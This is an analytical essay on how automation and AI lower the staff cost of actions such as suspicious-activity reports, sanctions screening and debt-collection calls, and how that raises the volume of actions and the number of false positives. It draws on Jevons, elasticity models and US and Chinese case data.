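# How Removing a Labor Bottleneck Through AI Changes What Organizations Choose to Do

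## What a staff limit does, and what happens when it goes

An agency that hands part of its casework to software can either do the same amount of work with fewer people or keep its people and do far more. Economists mostly ask what this choice means for jobs. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), for instance, notes that a productivity gain can raise employment or wages if demand for the output grows fast enough, and that firms may cut either one if demand stays the same. The choice also affects the people the agency fines, tracks, bills or reports.

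Many organizations do less of something than their goals and the law would allow because each instance takes staff time. A debt collector leaves some claims unpursued, and a police force lacks the officers to follow everyone it would like to. A labor bottleneck is a limit on how often an organization acts that comes from the staff time each action takes. An action is a single thing the organization does to someone, such as a report to the authorities, a phone call, a debt notice, the tracking of one person or a strike on one target. These actions differ greatly in gravity, but staff time limits all of them in the same way.

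Simpler technology than AI can also remove the bottleneck. A roadside camera with a fixed speed setting does most of the work a police officer would do to issue a speeding fine, and a program that compares two government databases can send a debt notice without a clerk. Both cut the staff time per action, as does a language model that reads bank records. These older systems are therefore useful evidence about AI, although AI can make judgments that a fixed rule cannot.

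### Queues and thresholds

Staff time can hold an organization back in two quite different ways, and it is easy to run them together.

One kind of staff limit is a hard ceiling. The organization has more worthwhile cases than staff hours to handle them, so the rest wait or are refused. Legal aid in the United States works like this. Chang (2026) reports in *AI, Legal Labor, and the Jevons Paradox* that groups funded by the Legal Services Corporation, which pays for civil legal help for poor Americans, receive nearly two million requests a year and turn away 49% of them for lack of resources. Those refused requests are latent demand, meaning work the organization already wanted to do but lacked the staff for. If the same lawyers could handle each matter in half the time, they could take on nearly everyone who now asks, assuming the new matters are no harder than the old.

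The other is a cost threshold. The organization compares what a case would bring in with what it would cost to pursue, and drops the case if it isn't worth the cost. There may be no queue, and often there is no written record of the dropped cases. Strictly speaking, these cases are not latent demand, because the organization did not want them at the old cost, though it would have wanted them if they had been cheaper.

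The difference matters because it affects which cases come in when the limit goes. If a queue runs in order of arrival, the people at the back have cases about as good as those at the front, and clearing it changes the number of actions and little else. Cases below a cost threshold are by construction worse than the ones above it. (Many real organizations blur this by picking the best cases out of the queue first. Their ceiling then behaves much like a threshold, and the leftovers are weaker too.)

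### A hundred cases

Suppose an agency has a hundred possible cases, with expected recoveries of $1, $2, and so on up to $100. It pursues a case only if the expected recovery is more than the cost of working the case.

At a cost of $80 per case, the agency pursues the 20 cases worth $81 to $100, which bring in $90.50 on average. If software cuts the cost to $5, the agency pursues the 95 cases worth $6 or more, and the average recovery falls to $53. The 75 added cases average only $43, and none would have been worth opening before.

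| Cost per case | Cases worth pursuing | Average recovery | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | 20 | $90.50 | $1,600 |
| $50 | 50 | $75.50 | $2,500 |
| $20 | 80 | $60.50 | $1,600 |
| $5 | 95 | $53.00 | $475 |

The agency's net gain rises from $210 to $4,560. The agency is still acting rationally and applying the same rule as before, but weaker cases now pass it.

The harm from pursuing a weaker case depends on why its expected recovery is low. An expected $30 might be a debt of $30 that the person certainly owes, or a debt of $300 with a one-in-ten chance of being real. In the second kind of case, the agency is chasing somebody who owes nothing nine times out of ten. Such a person is a false positive, meaning a person, payment or object that a system wrongly flags. Even at an unchanged error rate, more actions bring more false positives. The agency's $5 cost also leaves out any time,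 worry or legal fees the notice causes the recipient. When each case cost the agency $80, that expense unintentionally protected most of these people, and the protection disappears when the cost drops.

### How much more?

Demand expansion is the rise in the number of actions that follows when each one becomes cheaper or faster. Its size depends on the elasticity: the percentage rise in the number of actions for each one percent fall in the cost of an action. If the elasticity stays the same at every cost, the relation is

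N = k × c^(−e)

where N is the number of actions, c is the cost of one, e is the elasticity and k is a constant that sets the scale. Total spending is cost times number:

c × N = k × c^(1−e)

The exponent 1 − e determines how total spending changes when an action gets cheaper. Spending falls if e is below 1, stays the same if e is exactly 1, and rises if e is above 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, halving the cost raises the number of actions by about 41% and cuts spending by 29%. With an elasticity of 2, it quadruples the number of actions and doubles spending.

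Real elasticities need not be constant, as the hundred cases show. When the cost per case falls from $80 to $50, the agency's spending rises from $1,600 to $2,500, so the elasticity is above 1. A forecast based only on that range would have predicted that spending would keep growing. Below $50, however, the agency starts to run out of cases, so each further cut adds proportionally fewer of them, and spending falls to $475 at $5. Over the whole fall from $80 to $5, the elasticity averages roughly 0.56.

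With a hard ceiling on staff hours and a long queue, halving the time per action doubles the number of actions, so the elasticity is exactly 1 until the queue is empty. In Chang's example of a legal aid clinic, if technology cuts the labor cost of defending a tenant by 80%, the clinic can represent five tenants for what one used to cost. Once everyone in the queue has a lawyer, further savings add no actions unless the clinic changes what it takes on.

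The number of actions can therefore rise while the number of staff falls, which makes headcount a poor guide to how much an organization is doing. If the whole cost of a case is wages at $40 an hour, an $80 case takes two hours and a $5 case takes seven and a half minutes. Twenty cases used to need 40 hours of work, and 95 cases now need fewer than 12, so the agency acts almost five times as often with about 70% less labor. Staff can shrink even when e is above 1, but only if the machine cuts staff time per action by a larger proportion than it cuts the total cost per action. For example, if the cost per action falls to a tenth and e is 1.2, the number of actions goes up nearly sixteenfold and spending rises by almost 60%. But if staff time per action has fallen to a twentieth, total staff hours still drop by about a fifth.

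*The Last Human Gate* (Canale, 2026), an analysis of how companies review their own projects, explains why automating most cases need not cut staff in proportion. Suppose software takes 80% of the cases, and the remaining 20% are hard ones that always took twice the average time. Those hard cases took up 40% of the old hours. If each now takes 50% longer, they need 60% of the old hours. Any human review of the automated cases, in which a person checks the software's output before the organization acts on it, adds to that total.

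Human review is also a common candidate for the next bottleneck, which is whatever limits the number of actions once staff time no longer does. Other candidates are the courts, the supply of munitions, and a lack of further cases worth pursuing, as in the bottom row of the table. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models AI-assisted enforcement and finds that partial investment in detection can produce congestion instead of deterrence, especially where flagged violations need human review.

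So c in the formula has to be the full cost of an action. Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, makes this point about machine evaluation, which is software that scores, checks or ranks things for an organization. A call to a model may cost almost nothing, but somebody still has to assemble the evidence, set the criteria and deal with the exceptions. Hill expects that if the full cost falls far enough, a firm that used to sample a tenth of its transactions might check all of them, or judge a proposal against twenty criteria instead of three. This is a hypothesis, and use may hardly grow if the firm had little latent demand, if the extra checks are worth little, if the law restricts automation or if nobody trusts the evaluator.

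### Jevons and the coal question

The idea that efficiency can increase use is older than computers. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient engines and furnaces would use up Britain's coal sooner, contrary to the belief at the time that they would make it last longer.

Jevons reasoned that the coal an industry burns is the number of works multiplied by the average amount each one burns. If a blast furnace needs less coal per ton of iron, profits rise, new capital comes in, the price of iron falls and people buy more of it. Eventually the larger number of furnaces more than makes up for the saving in each. This is the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently raises total use of it because demand grows by more than the saving. His most striking example was Scotland, where coal per ton of iron had fallen to less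 than a third of its old level and total coal consumption had risen tenfold, so iron output must have grown at least thirtyfold. More efficient furnaces probably don't explain all of that growth, since demand for iron would have risen anyway as the economy grew, and Jevons shows only that the rise in coal use followed the gain in efficiency.

Jevons also gave an example of a cost threshold. Thomas Savery's early steam engine wasted so much heat that hardly anyone could afford to run it. In Jevons's words, "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". Later engineers made the engine more efficient, and coal consumption rose sharply.

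Jevons did not think the rule held everywhere. He excluded household fires, which used about a third of the nation's coal, and accepted that coal saved there would mostly stay saved. A family with a more efficient grate does not start heating more houses. Later economists have found that the full paradox is the exception. They call the share of an expected saving lost to extra use the rebound, and the paradox requires a rebound of more than 100%. Chang cites a 2016 review by Kenneth Gillingham, David Rapson and Gernot Wagner that put the usual rebound for energy at 20% to 40%, before wider effects on prices, and a 2007 British survey that concluded full reversals may be rare. In the formula, a rebound of 20% to 40% corresponds to an elasticity well below 1.

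### From coal to labor

Jevons himself extended the argument to workers. He wrote that new machinery puts people out of work for a while, but that demand for the cheaper product then increases employment. He offered seamstresses as proof, saying that the sewing machine had often raised their wages.

The economist James Bessen supplied the modern version, using bank tellers. As Chang retells it, cash machines cut the number of tellers a branch needed from about 20 in 1988 to 13 in 2004. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the number of urban branches rose by 43%. Together, these figures imply about 7% fewer tellers overall, so the new branches nearly made up for the jobs lost to the machines. Chang also reports that teller employment grew by some 123,000 jobs, but over a different period, 1999 to 2009.

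The number of bank branches rose until 2010, when it peaked at more than 90,000, and has since fallen by roughly 20,000, according to the Richmond Fed, one of the US central bank's regional banks. Teller employment has dropped nearly 30% since 2010, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*, which attributes the decline to digital banking, mobile apps and automation. This is consistent with Bessen's general claim that the effect of AI on employment depends on how elastic demand is, but it counts against treating the tellers as proof that automation creates jobs. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) gives two conditions for the paradox to hold for an occupation. Buyers must respond strongly to a lower price, and the technology must not easily replace the people. Cash machines arguably left tellers with plenty to do, but banking apps remove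 much of the reason to visit a branch.

Chang applies the argument to lawyers with much more confidence, and expects AI to expand legal work in several ways. People who could not afford a lawyer will hire one. Businesses that send only their most valuable contracts for review will send all of them. Courts and clients will expect more thorough work, as they did after computerized case research arrived in 1973, and lawyers will have new tasks such as checking AI output for errors. And if complying with rules becomes cheap, lawmakers will have one less reason to hold back from writing more of them.

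Chang's prediction that more legal work will get done is mostly plausible, because the unmet need is enormous. Low-income Americans get inadequate help or none for 92% of their civil legal problems. The prediction that lawyers will have more work is less certain. It assumes that efficiency always raises total consumption, which the energy studies in the same essay do not support, and it depends on AI staying unable to do the parts of the job that lawyers would keep. But anyone interested in what organizations do to people doesn't need to settle the question about lawyers, because a person who gets sued is affected only by how much legal work gets done.

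### Where the paradox gets stretched

AI executives like to cite the Jevons paradox, in which making something cheaper leads people to buy so much more of it that they spend more on it in total. When Microsoft's Satya Nadella wrote "Jevons paradox strikes again!" in 2025, he meant that cheaper AI would send its use soaring. In *Will Neural Scaling Laws Activate Jevons’ Paradox in AI Labor Markets?*, Narayanan and Pace (2025) suspect that talk of this kind "could be viewed as a sleight-of-hand". They argue that the sums companies are investing point to a separate, more ambitious aim of taking over spending that now goes to human work. In their model, buyers choose between human-made and AI-made goods, and cheaper AI wins a larger share of the money only if it is a good enough substitute for the human version. AI use can therefore soar while people have less work, and citing the paradox does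 not show otherwise.

It is also a stretch to call any rise in volume a Jevons paradox. The agency with a hundred cases went from 20 actions to 95 but spent 70% less, so demand expanded greatly without a paradox. The 75 additional people who got a letter are affected whatever the agency's total budget. Added actions are therefore worth worrying about whenever e is above zero, which is a much lower bar than the paradox requires.

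In the market cases, the person who receives the extra output also usually wants it. Nobody has to hire a lawyer just because lawyers got cheaper. With a debt notice, the organization wants the output and somebody else receives it, so we can't presume that everyone is better off when volume rises. The writer Cal Newport gives a mild example in a blog post on the paradox. Email and chat tools save the sender time, but people now send so many more messages that the average office worker is interrupted every two minutes.

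### Three responses

An organization that loses its labor bottleneck and does not simply bank the savings can do three things with the new capacity.

The organization can use the added capacity to clear its backlog. The new actions then look like the old ones, and their number stops growing when the backlog is gone. This is the most benign response if the old actions were justified, but if they were not, the organization repeats the same wrong more often.

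An organization can lower its threshold for acting, as the agency did with its hundred cases. The average result then falls, with less money recovered per notice or a smaller share of reports leading to anything. A falling average is not conclusive, since many bad new cases from outside would also lower it. But if the average holds steady while volume rises sharply, that is decent evidence that the threshold has not changed.

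An organization can also take up a new purpose. Jevons noticed that once iron became cheap, people found new uses for it. Narayanan and Pace observe that the later uses of electricity dwarfed lighting, though many took years to appear. Similarly, a system bought for one job may make another affordable. This response is the hardest to measure, because there is no earlier count for comparison, and the hardest to forecast from recorded cases.

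The three call for different restraints. A deployment limit is a rule, contract term or design choice that restricts what an AI system may be used for, or how often. A limit that lists permitted purposes can stop an organization from adopting a new purpose. It does not stop an organization from doing the same thing as before to five times as many people, on weaker grounds. To prevent that, the limit would have to cap the number of actions or set a minimum strength for each case.

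## Banks' suspicious-activity reports and sanctions screening

US banks help the government enforce the law by reporting customers whose transactions look criminal and freezing the property of people and organizations on official sanctions lists. Software took over much of the searching for both tasks years before modern AI, which left a long record of what followed. Banks now file more than thirteen times as many reports as in 2000, and the number of parties under US sanctions grew tenfold between 2000 and 2021. Easier searching probably contributed a good deal to the growth in reports and much less to the growth in sanctions.

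### From a deposit to a report

The Bank Secrecy Act, passed in 1970 and since amended, requires banks to report suspicious transactions, usually those of $5,000 or more, to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that administers the law. The steps below follow *Bank Secrecy Act* (2009), a study by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

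Suppose a restaurant owner deposits $9,500 in cash three days in a row. Banks must report every cash transaction above $10,000, so deposits just below that amount may mean the customer is trying to avoid the report, which is a crime called structuring. A teller might notice, but at a large bank the alert more often comes from software that compares the deposits with a fixed rule or with the customer's usual pattern.

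An analyst then looks at the account. If the restaurant had a busy holiday weekend, the analyst closes the alert and notes the reason. If nothing explains the deposits, the alert becomes a case, an investigator gathers the records, and a compliance officer decides whether to file a suspicious activity report. The bank has 30 days to file after first detecting the activity, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect.

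The report then goes into a database that 464 law enforcement, regulatory and security agencies can search with FinCEN's tool, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The law forbids the bank to tell the customer about the report, so the customer has no chance to explain the activity.

The monitoring software of the 2000s ran mainly on rules and customer profiles, and was not AI in today's sense. It flagged activity for people to review, so staff time could still be a bottleneck. In 2018 the US Justice Department charged U.S. Bank with capping the number of alerts its software produced based on how many staff it had to review them. The bank paid $613 million in penalties to several agencies.

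### Fourfold in seven years

Reports from banks, thrifts and credit unions rose from about 163,000 in 2000 to 649,000 in 2007. These institutions had to file throughout the period, so their reports are a better guide than the total for all industries. That total rose almost eightfold, largely because new rules extended filing to money-transfer firms and other businesses that had not filed before.

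| Year | Reports by banks, thrifts and credit unions | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 162,720 | |
| 2001 | 203,528 | +25% |
| 2002 | 273,823 | +35% |
| 2003 | 288,343 | +5% |
| 2004 | 381,671 | +32% |
| 2005 | 522,655 | +37% |
| 2006 | 567,080 | +8% |
| 2007 | 649,176 | +14% |

GAO asked regulators, law enforcement agencies, the five largest filers and 15 randomly selected institutions why this had happened. The two causes they named most often were automated monitoring, which found far more unusual activity than staff could find by hand, and several well-publicized penalties that had frightened the industry. In 2004 Riggs Bank received a $25 million penalty, and AmSouth Bank forfeited $40 million and paid another $10 million, both partly for failing to report suspicious activity.

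The yearly figures fit either explanation. Filings jumped in 2004 and 2005, when the penalties came, but they had also grown quickly in 2001 and 2002, before those cases. That earlier growth doesn't show the effect of software alone either, because the September 11 attacks and the Patriot Act, which widened the reporting rules, fell in the same years.

GAO concluded that nobody could determine how much each cause had contributed, because the evidence for them was subjective. FinCEN's data count finished reports but do not show why a bank filed each one. Even better records would not fully separate the two causes, because their effects multiply. For example, a bank that files 100 reports a year would file 400 if new software doubled the number of odd transactions it found and fear of a fine doubled the share it reported. Either change alone would have produced 200, so 100 of the 300 extra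 reports exist only because both happened and cannot be credited to one cause. Comparing banks that installed software in different years might still have narrowed the range of estimates for each cause's contribution.

Some banks told GAO that they filed reports they thought unnecessary so that examiners would not criticize them later, a practice the industry calls defensive filing. Its extent is uncertain. Most of the low-volume filers said they sometimes did it, while some high-volume filers said they generally did not. Separate analyses by FinCEN and a banking regulator found little sign of it. The parties also disagreed about what counts as defensive filing. FinCEN did not consider a report defensive merely because the bank was unsure and filed out of caution.

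The Atlanta Fed, another regional central bank, pointed out in 2009 that banking transactions had grown, though probably not by enough to explain the rise in reports, and that crime itself might have increased. It also noted that banks were using the reports for identity theft and consumer fraud as well as money laundering. This looks like a new use for an existing system, and it continued. Check fraud was the most common category in bank filings from 2022 through 2024, according to *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), a summary of FinCEN data by the accounting firm Forvis Mazars.

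Banks and credit unions filed 2.193 million suspicious-activity reports in 2025, nearly 8% more than in 2024. Growth averaged about 22% a year from 2000 to 2007 and about 7% a year from 2007 to 2025. The steepest rise came with older, cruder software, and there has not yet been a comparable rise with machine learning. One possible reason is that a bank switches from manual to automated searching only once.

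FinCEN puts the number of suspicious-activity reports from all industries at 4.8 million in fiscal year 2025, up from 4.3 million in 2022. Forvis Mazars puts it at 4.1 million for calendar year 2025. Follow-up reports might explain the gap, which is too wide to come from the different twelve-month periods. Butler (2026), in *More SARs, not better ones*, a Thomson Reuters Institute article, estimates that reports on continuing activity and corrections to old reports add about 20% to the usual published count.

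### Crying wolf

Fear of fines can lead banks to file more reports and make those reports less useful. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, a 2007 International Monetary Fund working paper by the economist Előd Takáts, models how this happens. In the model, the bank knows more about its customers than the government does, and the government uses the bank's reports to choose whom to investigate. The government fines the bank for not reporting a customer who turns out to be a money launderer. A moderate fine gives the bank good reason to look carefully and report what it finds, but a very large fine gives it reason to report nearly everybody. The government then learns almost nothing from the reports, because they no longer separate suspicious customers from ordinary ones.

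A stripped-down version shows where automation comes in. Let p be the chance that a customer is a launderer whom the government will later catch, F the fine for having missed that customer, and r the cost of filing a report. The bank saves money by filing whenever

p × F > r, or equivalently p > r / F

If a report costs $100 and the fine is $1 million, the bank should report anyone with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of bringing on a fine. If software cuts the cost of a report to $10, the threshold drops to 1 in 100,000. Raising the fine to $10 million instead would have the same effect. Cheaper reports and heavier fines both lower the ratio r / F, which is another reason it is hard to tell how much of the growth after 2000 came from each.

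Takáts proposed lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report. The fee would restore some of the cost that automation removes, so a bank would file a report only if it thought the report was worth the fee.

Weak reports may do the government little harm if investigators can search them by computer. Law enforcement officials told GAO that a report may prove useful months or years later, when its subject turns up in another case. But being able to search the reports doesn't help the innocent customers in the database or change the bank's incentives. Jim Richards, a former head of anti-money-laundering work at Wells Fargo, told Butler that no bank has ever got into trouble for filing too much. If he is right, a needless report costs the bank only r, which is falling.

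### How many reports does anyone use?

The number of reports that contribute to an investigation is unknown. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that law enforcement agencies largely do not collect data on their use of the reports, so FinCEN hears little about whether a filing affected a case. The available figures measure use in different ways, and some make the reports look much more useful than others do.

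Investigators do consult the database. In an earlier GAO survey of six federal agencies, more than 72% of personnel said they had used Bank Secrecy Act reports in their investigations between 2015 and 2018. FinCEN counted 63.9 million searches in fiscal 2025, nearly all by agencies with the data built into their own systems. In its survey of about 1,400 users, 86% said the data had been used to open a new investigation or examination, though FinCEN warns that low response rates may limit the value of the results. These figures don't measure what share of the reports is useful, because investigators could rely on the database even if most of the reports in it went unread.

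In fiscal 2025, 88.6% of the cases opened by criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, had at least one filing of some kind on the main subject. But only 11.7% of their investigations began from a filing, and about nine in ten of those began from a suspicious activity report. These reports therefore started roughly one investigation in ten, and in most of the others the filings could at best add to what investigators already had. The agency's 98% conviction rate in cases with filings is little evidence that the filings helped, because there is no matching rate for cases without them.

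FinCEN also lists about 20,000 suspicious activity reports that involved subjects of five FBI programs in fiscal 2025. That is 0.4% of the 4.8 million filed that year. The share of useful reports must be higher, because this figure leaves out other agencies and any use in later years.

The most direct measurement of how often investigators open banks' reports covers currency transaction reports. GAO found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's portal to open only about 5.4% of those filed from 2014 through 2023. Banks file them on every cash transaction above $10,000, whether or not anything seems wrong, so investigators probably open a larger share of suspicious activity reports. How much larger is unknown. Without a yearly figure for suspicious activity reports, we can't check whether the average report has become less useful as the number has grown, as we would expect if banks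 had lowered their threshold for filing.

### AI agents and the alert queue

Newer systems do part of the judging as well as the searching. Google said in 2023 that its machine-learning monitor had found two to four times as much confirmed suspicious activity at HSBC as the previous system, while producing 60% fewer alerts. These are a vendor's figures about its own product, but if other banks get similar results, such systems would save analysts' time and still give banks more to report.

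AI agents go further and handle a case from the first screening through the decision to the written report. Butler wrote in April 2026 that banks were just beginning to use them. A small team that now handles a few cases a week might handle dozens, and Butler expects a surge in reports over the next two to four years. Richards also expects agents to bring more reports, "not necessarily better and fewer" ones.

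This forecast can't be tested against the 2025 figures, because agents were hardly in use then. Its direction seems right to the extent that banks still have more leads than their investigators can pursue, or would file on weaker leads if filing took less work. It could be wrong if agents are useful mainly for finding innocent explanations. An analyst short of time may file on an odd payment to be safe, while an agent with time to check the invoices could close the case. However, the bank would have to trust the agent's judgment enough to defend it to an examiner, and filing unnecessarily is safer for the bank than wrongly closing a case.

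If agents do raise the total, the rise could come quickly, because a few compliance departments could change the national figure on their own. Ten filers accounted for about 45% of all reports in fiscal 2024, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024*. Butler notes that the largest institutions file more than 500 a day, while the average community bank files fewer than one a week.

FinCEN has meanwhile made it easier for banks not to file suspicious activity reports. In October 2025, it and the banking regulators told banks that a cash transaction near the $10,000 threshold does not by itself call for a report. They also said that a bank need not carry out a separate review after each report to see whether the activity has continued, and need not document a decision not to file. The last change matters because when an analyst has to write up the reasons for closing a case, filing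 may be hardly more work than closing it.

Sidley's *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities* (2026), a law firm's commentary, relays FinCEN's claim that its deregulatory efforts have saved $10 billion. Richards points out that the looser approach to continuing activity won't change the published number of reports, because those totals never included follow-up reports. The guidance also leaves in place the imbalance in Takáts's model, in which a bank pays heavily for a missed report and almost nothing for a needless one.

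Enforcement has eased as well. The law firm Paul, Weiss puts US penalties and seizures for money-laundering and sanctions violations at about $940 million in 2025, considerably lower than before. Yet filings rose to a record that year. Banks may be slow to respond to weaker enforcement, or they may still be influenced by earlier large cases. FinCEN's penalties for fiscal 2025, which include its October 2024 action against TD Bank, came to more than $1.3 billion.

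### From a name to a frozen account

In sanctions screening, banks compare the names of their customers, and usually the names on each payment, with a list published by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). The list of "specially designated nationals" includes people, companies, ships and other entities with which Americans may not do business.

Exact name matching would miss too much because even a well-known group's name can have several English spellings, such as Hizballah and Hezbollah. The software therefore scores near matches and holds a payment if the score passes a set level. An analyst compares the customer's date of birth, nationality, address and identity numbers with the entry on the list, and releases the payment if the customer is not the listed party. If the match is real, the bank blocks the property and reports it to OFAC. As U.S. Treasury's *The Treasury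 2021 Sanctions Review* (2021) explains, the owner keeps legal title to blocked money, but it goes into an interest-bearing account that nobody may use without OFAC's permission.

Analysts spend nearly all their screening time on false matches, and a longer sanctions list creates more of them. If a bank handles a million payments a day and each name on the list has a one in ten million chance of falsely matching any given payment, a list of 912 names produces about 91 false matches a day. Two analysts can clear these at ten minutes each. A list of 17,000 names produces 1,700 false matches a day and requires about 35 analysts, even though the software's error rate per name is the same.

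The financial-data company LSEG, which sells sanctions data, likewise says that each added name raises the cost of screening and that identifying a false positive usually takes human review. It also warns that banks may avoid whole types of business to escape the risk. That would hurt people who have never matched a name on any list.

### Did cheap screening lengthen the lists?

The Treasury counted 912 sanctioned parties in 2000 and 9,421 in 2021 (law firm Morrison Foerster, *No Surprises, But Fascinating Statistics on the Growth of Sanctions*, 2021). Over the same period, the number of legal authorities for sanctions rose from 69 to 176. By July 2026, the US lists held more than 17,000 names (Shalal, Reuters, 2026).

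Automation surely helped to make sanctions lists of this length workable, since nobody could check millions of payments against thousands of names by hand. But it doesn't by itself explain why the government added so many names.

The yearly additions to sanctions lists follow foreign policy closely. *Sanctions by the Numbers* (2023), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research group, counts 2,275 people and organizations added in 2022, against 743 the year before. Russia's invasion of Ukraine accounted for 1,698 of them. Without those, the figure would have fallen to 577, so the increase came from the war rather than from better screening software.

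CNAS's *Sanctions by the Numbers* (2026) reports that additions to the US sanctions list fell 44%, from 3,135 in 2024 to 1,764 in 2025, while AI was improving fast. The new Trump administration was trying to negotiate an end to the war in Ukraine and added only 74 Russian persons, compared with roughly 1,500 a year under Biden from 2022 through 2024. It put far more effort into Iran, and used its authority against international criminal groups more than any previous administration had in a single year. *2025 Sanctions Year in Review*, by the compliance company Castellum.AI, reports that the EU, the UK, Canada and Switzerland all expanded their sanctions in 2025. Banks there can buy much the same software as American banks, so the difference must be mainly due to policy.

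This is strong evidence against the idea that better screening automatically produces more sanctions. Cheap screening could still have a weaker effect by removing an objection that would otherwise have held governments back. The Treasury decides how many names to add, while banks pay for most of the checking. A government that doesn't bear this cost may not notice when it rises or falls. *The US Treasury Review of Economic Sanctions* (2021), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, asks whether sanctions have spread because they feel like "a cost-free non-military response" when people want the government to do something.

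The Treasury does eventually hear complaints about banks' screening costs. In 2026 it began removing old entries from its sanctions lists. U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Begins Sanctions Modernization Effort by Removing Outdated Entries* cites businesses that had to spend heavily on low-risk matches and possible false positives when they should have been looking for sophisticated evasion. The first round removed 76 entries, including dead people, scrapped ships and individuals whose entries had too little detail for a bank to screen against. The second round removed another 84, resolved 18 sets of duplicates and added details such as birth dates to other entries, according to U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Announces Second Round of Sanctions Removals, Updates in Modernization Initiative*. Those details should help an analyst or a machine more quickly clear innocent people who share a name with someone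 on the list.

A fourth round, on December 7, 2026, removed 63 more names. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Announces Fourth Round of Sanctions Modernization Actions* puts the total at over 1,100 listings removed or updated. Newsroom America's *Treasury Removes 63 Names From Sanctions List in Fourth Modernization Round* (2026) notes that this total goes back to the start of the administration and includes the end of whole programs, such as those for Syria and the West Bank, which were foreign policy decisions. More names than that were added in 2025 alone. The number of sanctioned parties still rose that year, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *International Trade 2025 Year-End Update*. So the burden of human review seems to have some effect on the length of the list, but a much smaller one than a war or a change of president.

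### Checking customers instead of payments

The European Union has dealt with the same burden by forbidding some checks. A 2024 regulation requires instant payments in euros to arrive within ten seconds. No analyst can investigate a possible match in that time, so banks that screened each payment rejected many legitimate ones.

Since January 2025, banks and other firms that offer instant euro payments have had to check their own customers against the EU's asset-freeze lists at least once a day, and immediately after any new listing. They may not check the payer or the payee against those lists while an instant payment is under way, because each side's bank should already have checked its own customer.

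This makes the number of false alarms depend on how many customers a bank has, rather than how often they pay each other. Under payment screening, a customer who shares a name with a sanctioned person can trigger an alert with every transfer, perhaps twenty times a month, at both banks involved. Under customer screening, the customer's own bank can check the match once and recheck it only if the list or the customer's details change.

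The arrangement relies on every bank keeping good records of its customers, and a careless bank can let a sanctioned person send money to customers of other banks. It covers only the EU's asset freezes, so banks may still screen instant payments against American lists, and they still monitor for money laundering as before.

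## Private debt collection by phone and lawsuit

Debt collectors contact people for profit, unlike banks, which report customers because the law requires it and earn nothing from doing so. Collectors weigh the cost of each call or lawsuit against the money it is likely to bring in, so their business is a good case for studying what happens when that cost falls. Software has made both calls and lawsuits much cheaper, and debt suits in US courts have risen steeply, but it is hard to show that the lower costs caused the rise.

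### Four cents on the dollar

When a borrower stops paying a credit card bill, the bank may try to collect for some months and then sell the debt. The buyer can try to collect the full amount and keeps whatever it recovers. The FTC, a US consumer-protection agency, studied more than 5,000 bundles of debt with a total face value of $143 billion. It reported in 2013 that buyers had paid about 4 cents per dollar of face value, and less for older debts.

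Suppose a firm buys a $600 debt for $24. It expects that 30 call attempts will give it a 12% chance of collecting $300, so calling brings in $36 on average. If each attempt costs $2 in staff time, calling costs $60 and the firm should not call. If each attempt costs 10 cents, calling costs $3, and the firm makes $9 after covering the purchase price.

A firm that owns the debt will call if an attempt costs less than $1.20, because it has already spent the $24. It will buy more debts like this one at $24 only if an attempt costs less than 40 cents. Cheaper calling therefore affects which debts firms buy as well as which ones they pursue. If every buyer can call for 10 cents, competition should push the price of this debt up toward $33, and most of the saving will go to the bank that sold it. The FTC notes that debt sales reduce lenders' losses and let them offer more credit at lower prices,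 so borrowers as a group may benefit somewhat, but this does little for the person who receives the 30 calls.

Some of the people who get these calls will not owe the debt. The FTC estimated that people disputed at least a million debts a year with debt buyers, who verified only about half of them. In most sales contracts, lenders expressly declined to vouch for the accuracy of their information.

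### Dialers and the seven-call limit

Most collection calls go unanswered. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a large online lender in China whose borrowers answered about 16% of calls from human collectors on the first day of calling. At that rate, a collector dialing by hand would need about six calls to reach one borrower. The first conversation with a borrower lasted 47 seconds on average. If each of the five unanswered calls took 30 seconds, the collector would spend two and a half minutes on them.

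An automatic dialer removes that wait. At set times of day, the lender's system calls the borrowers who have neither paid nor promised to pay, and connects a collector only when somebody answers. On the assumptions above, this cuts staff time per conversation by about three quarters. This doesn't require AI, since a person still does the talking.

A dialer also makes it easy to call the same person repeatedly. Since 1977, US law has banned repeated calls meant to harass, but collectors had no specific number to stay under until the federal consumer-finance regulator, the CFPB (2020), set one in Regulation F. The rule presumes that a collector has broken the ban if it calls someone more than seven times in seven days about a particular debt, or calls again within seven days of a conversation about it. A collector that stays within both limits is presumed to have complied with the ban, though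 evidence can overturn either presumption.

Because the limit applies to each debt, a person with three debts at the same agency could get 21 calls a week. The Code of Federal Regulations (2025) also excludes from the limit calls that don't connect to the number dialed and calls to which the person consented within the past week. Emails have no numerical limit, but the CFPB gives an example of a collector who stays within the call limit and still breaks the law because the calls and emails together amount to harassment.

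The rule protects each debtor from the worst uses of a dialer, but it does not limit how many debtors a firm may call. If a firm's costs fell, it could call ten times as many people and still comply.

### AI callers in China

The Chinese lender introduced AI callers in 2018 to handle its large caseload and save on labor. They spoke in an obviously synthetic voice, sorted the borrower's answer into one of seven categories, such as a request for more time, and gave a scripted reply.

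Choi and colleagues used a randomized experiment that the lender was already running. Each month, the lender randomly selected a tenth of the borrowers who had fallen behind for a second time and owed more than 300 yuan (about $42), then randomly split them into two groups. Human collectors called one group throughout. AI called the other from the second to the fifth day after the missed payment, and human collectors took over on the sixth. The researchers compared how much of the overdue amount each group had repaid, counting later payments slightly less.

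| Days since the missed payment | Shortfall of the group that AI called first, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9 |
| 5 | 12 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 30 | 0.8 |
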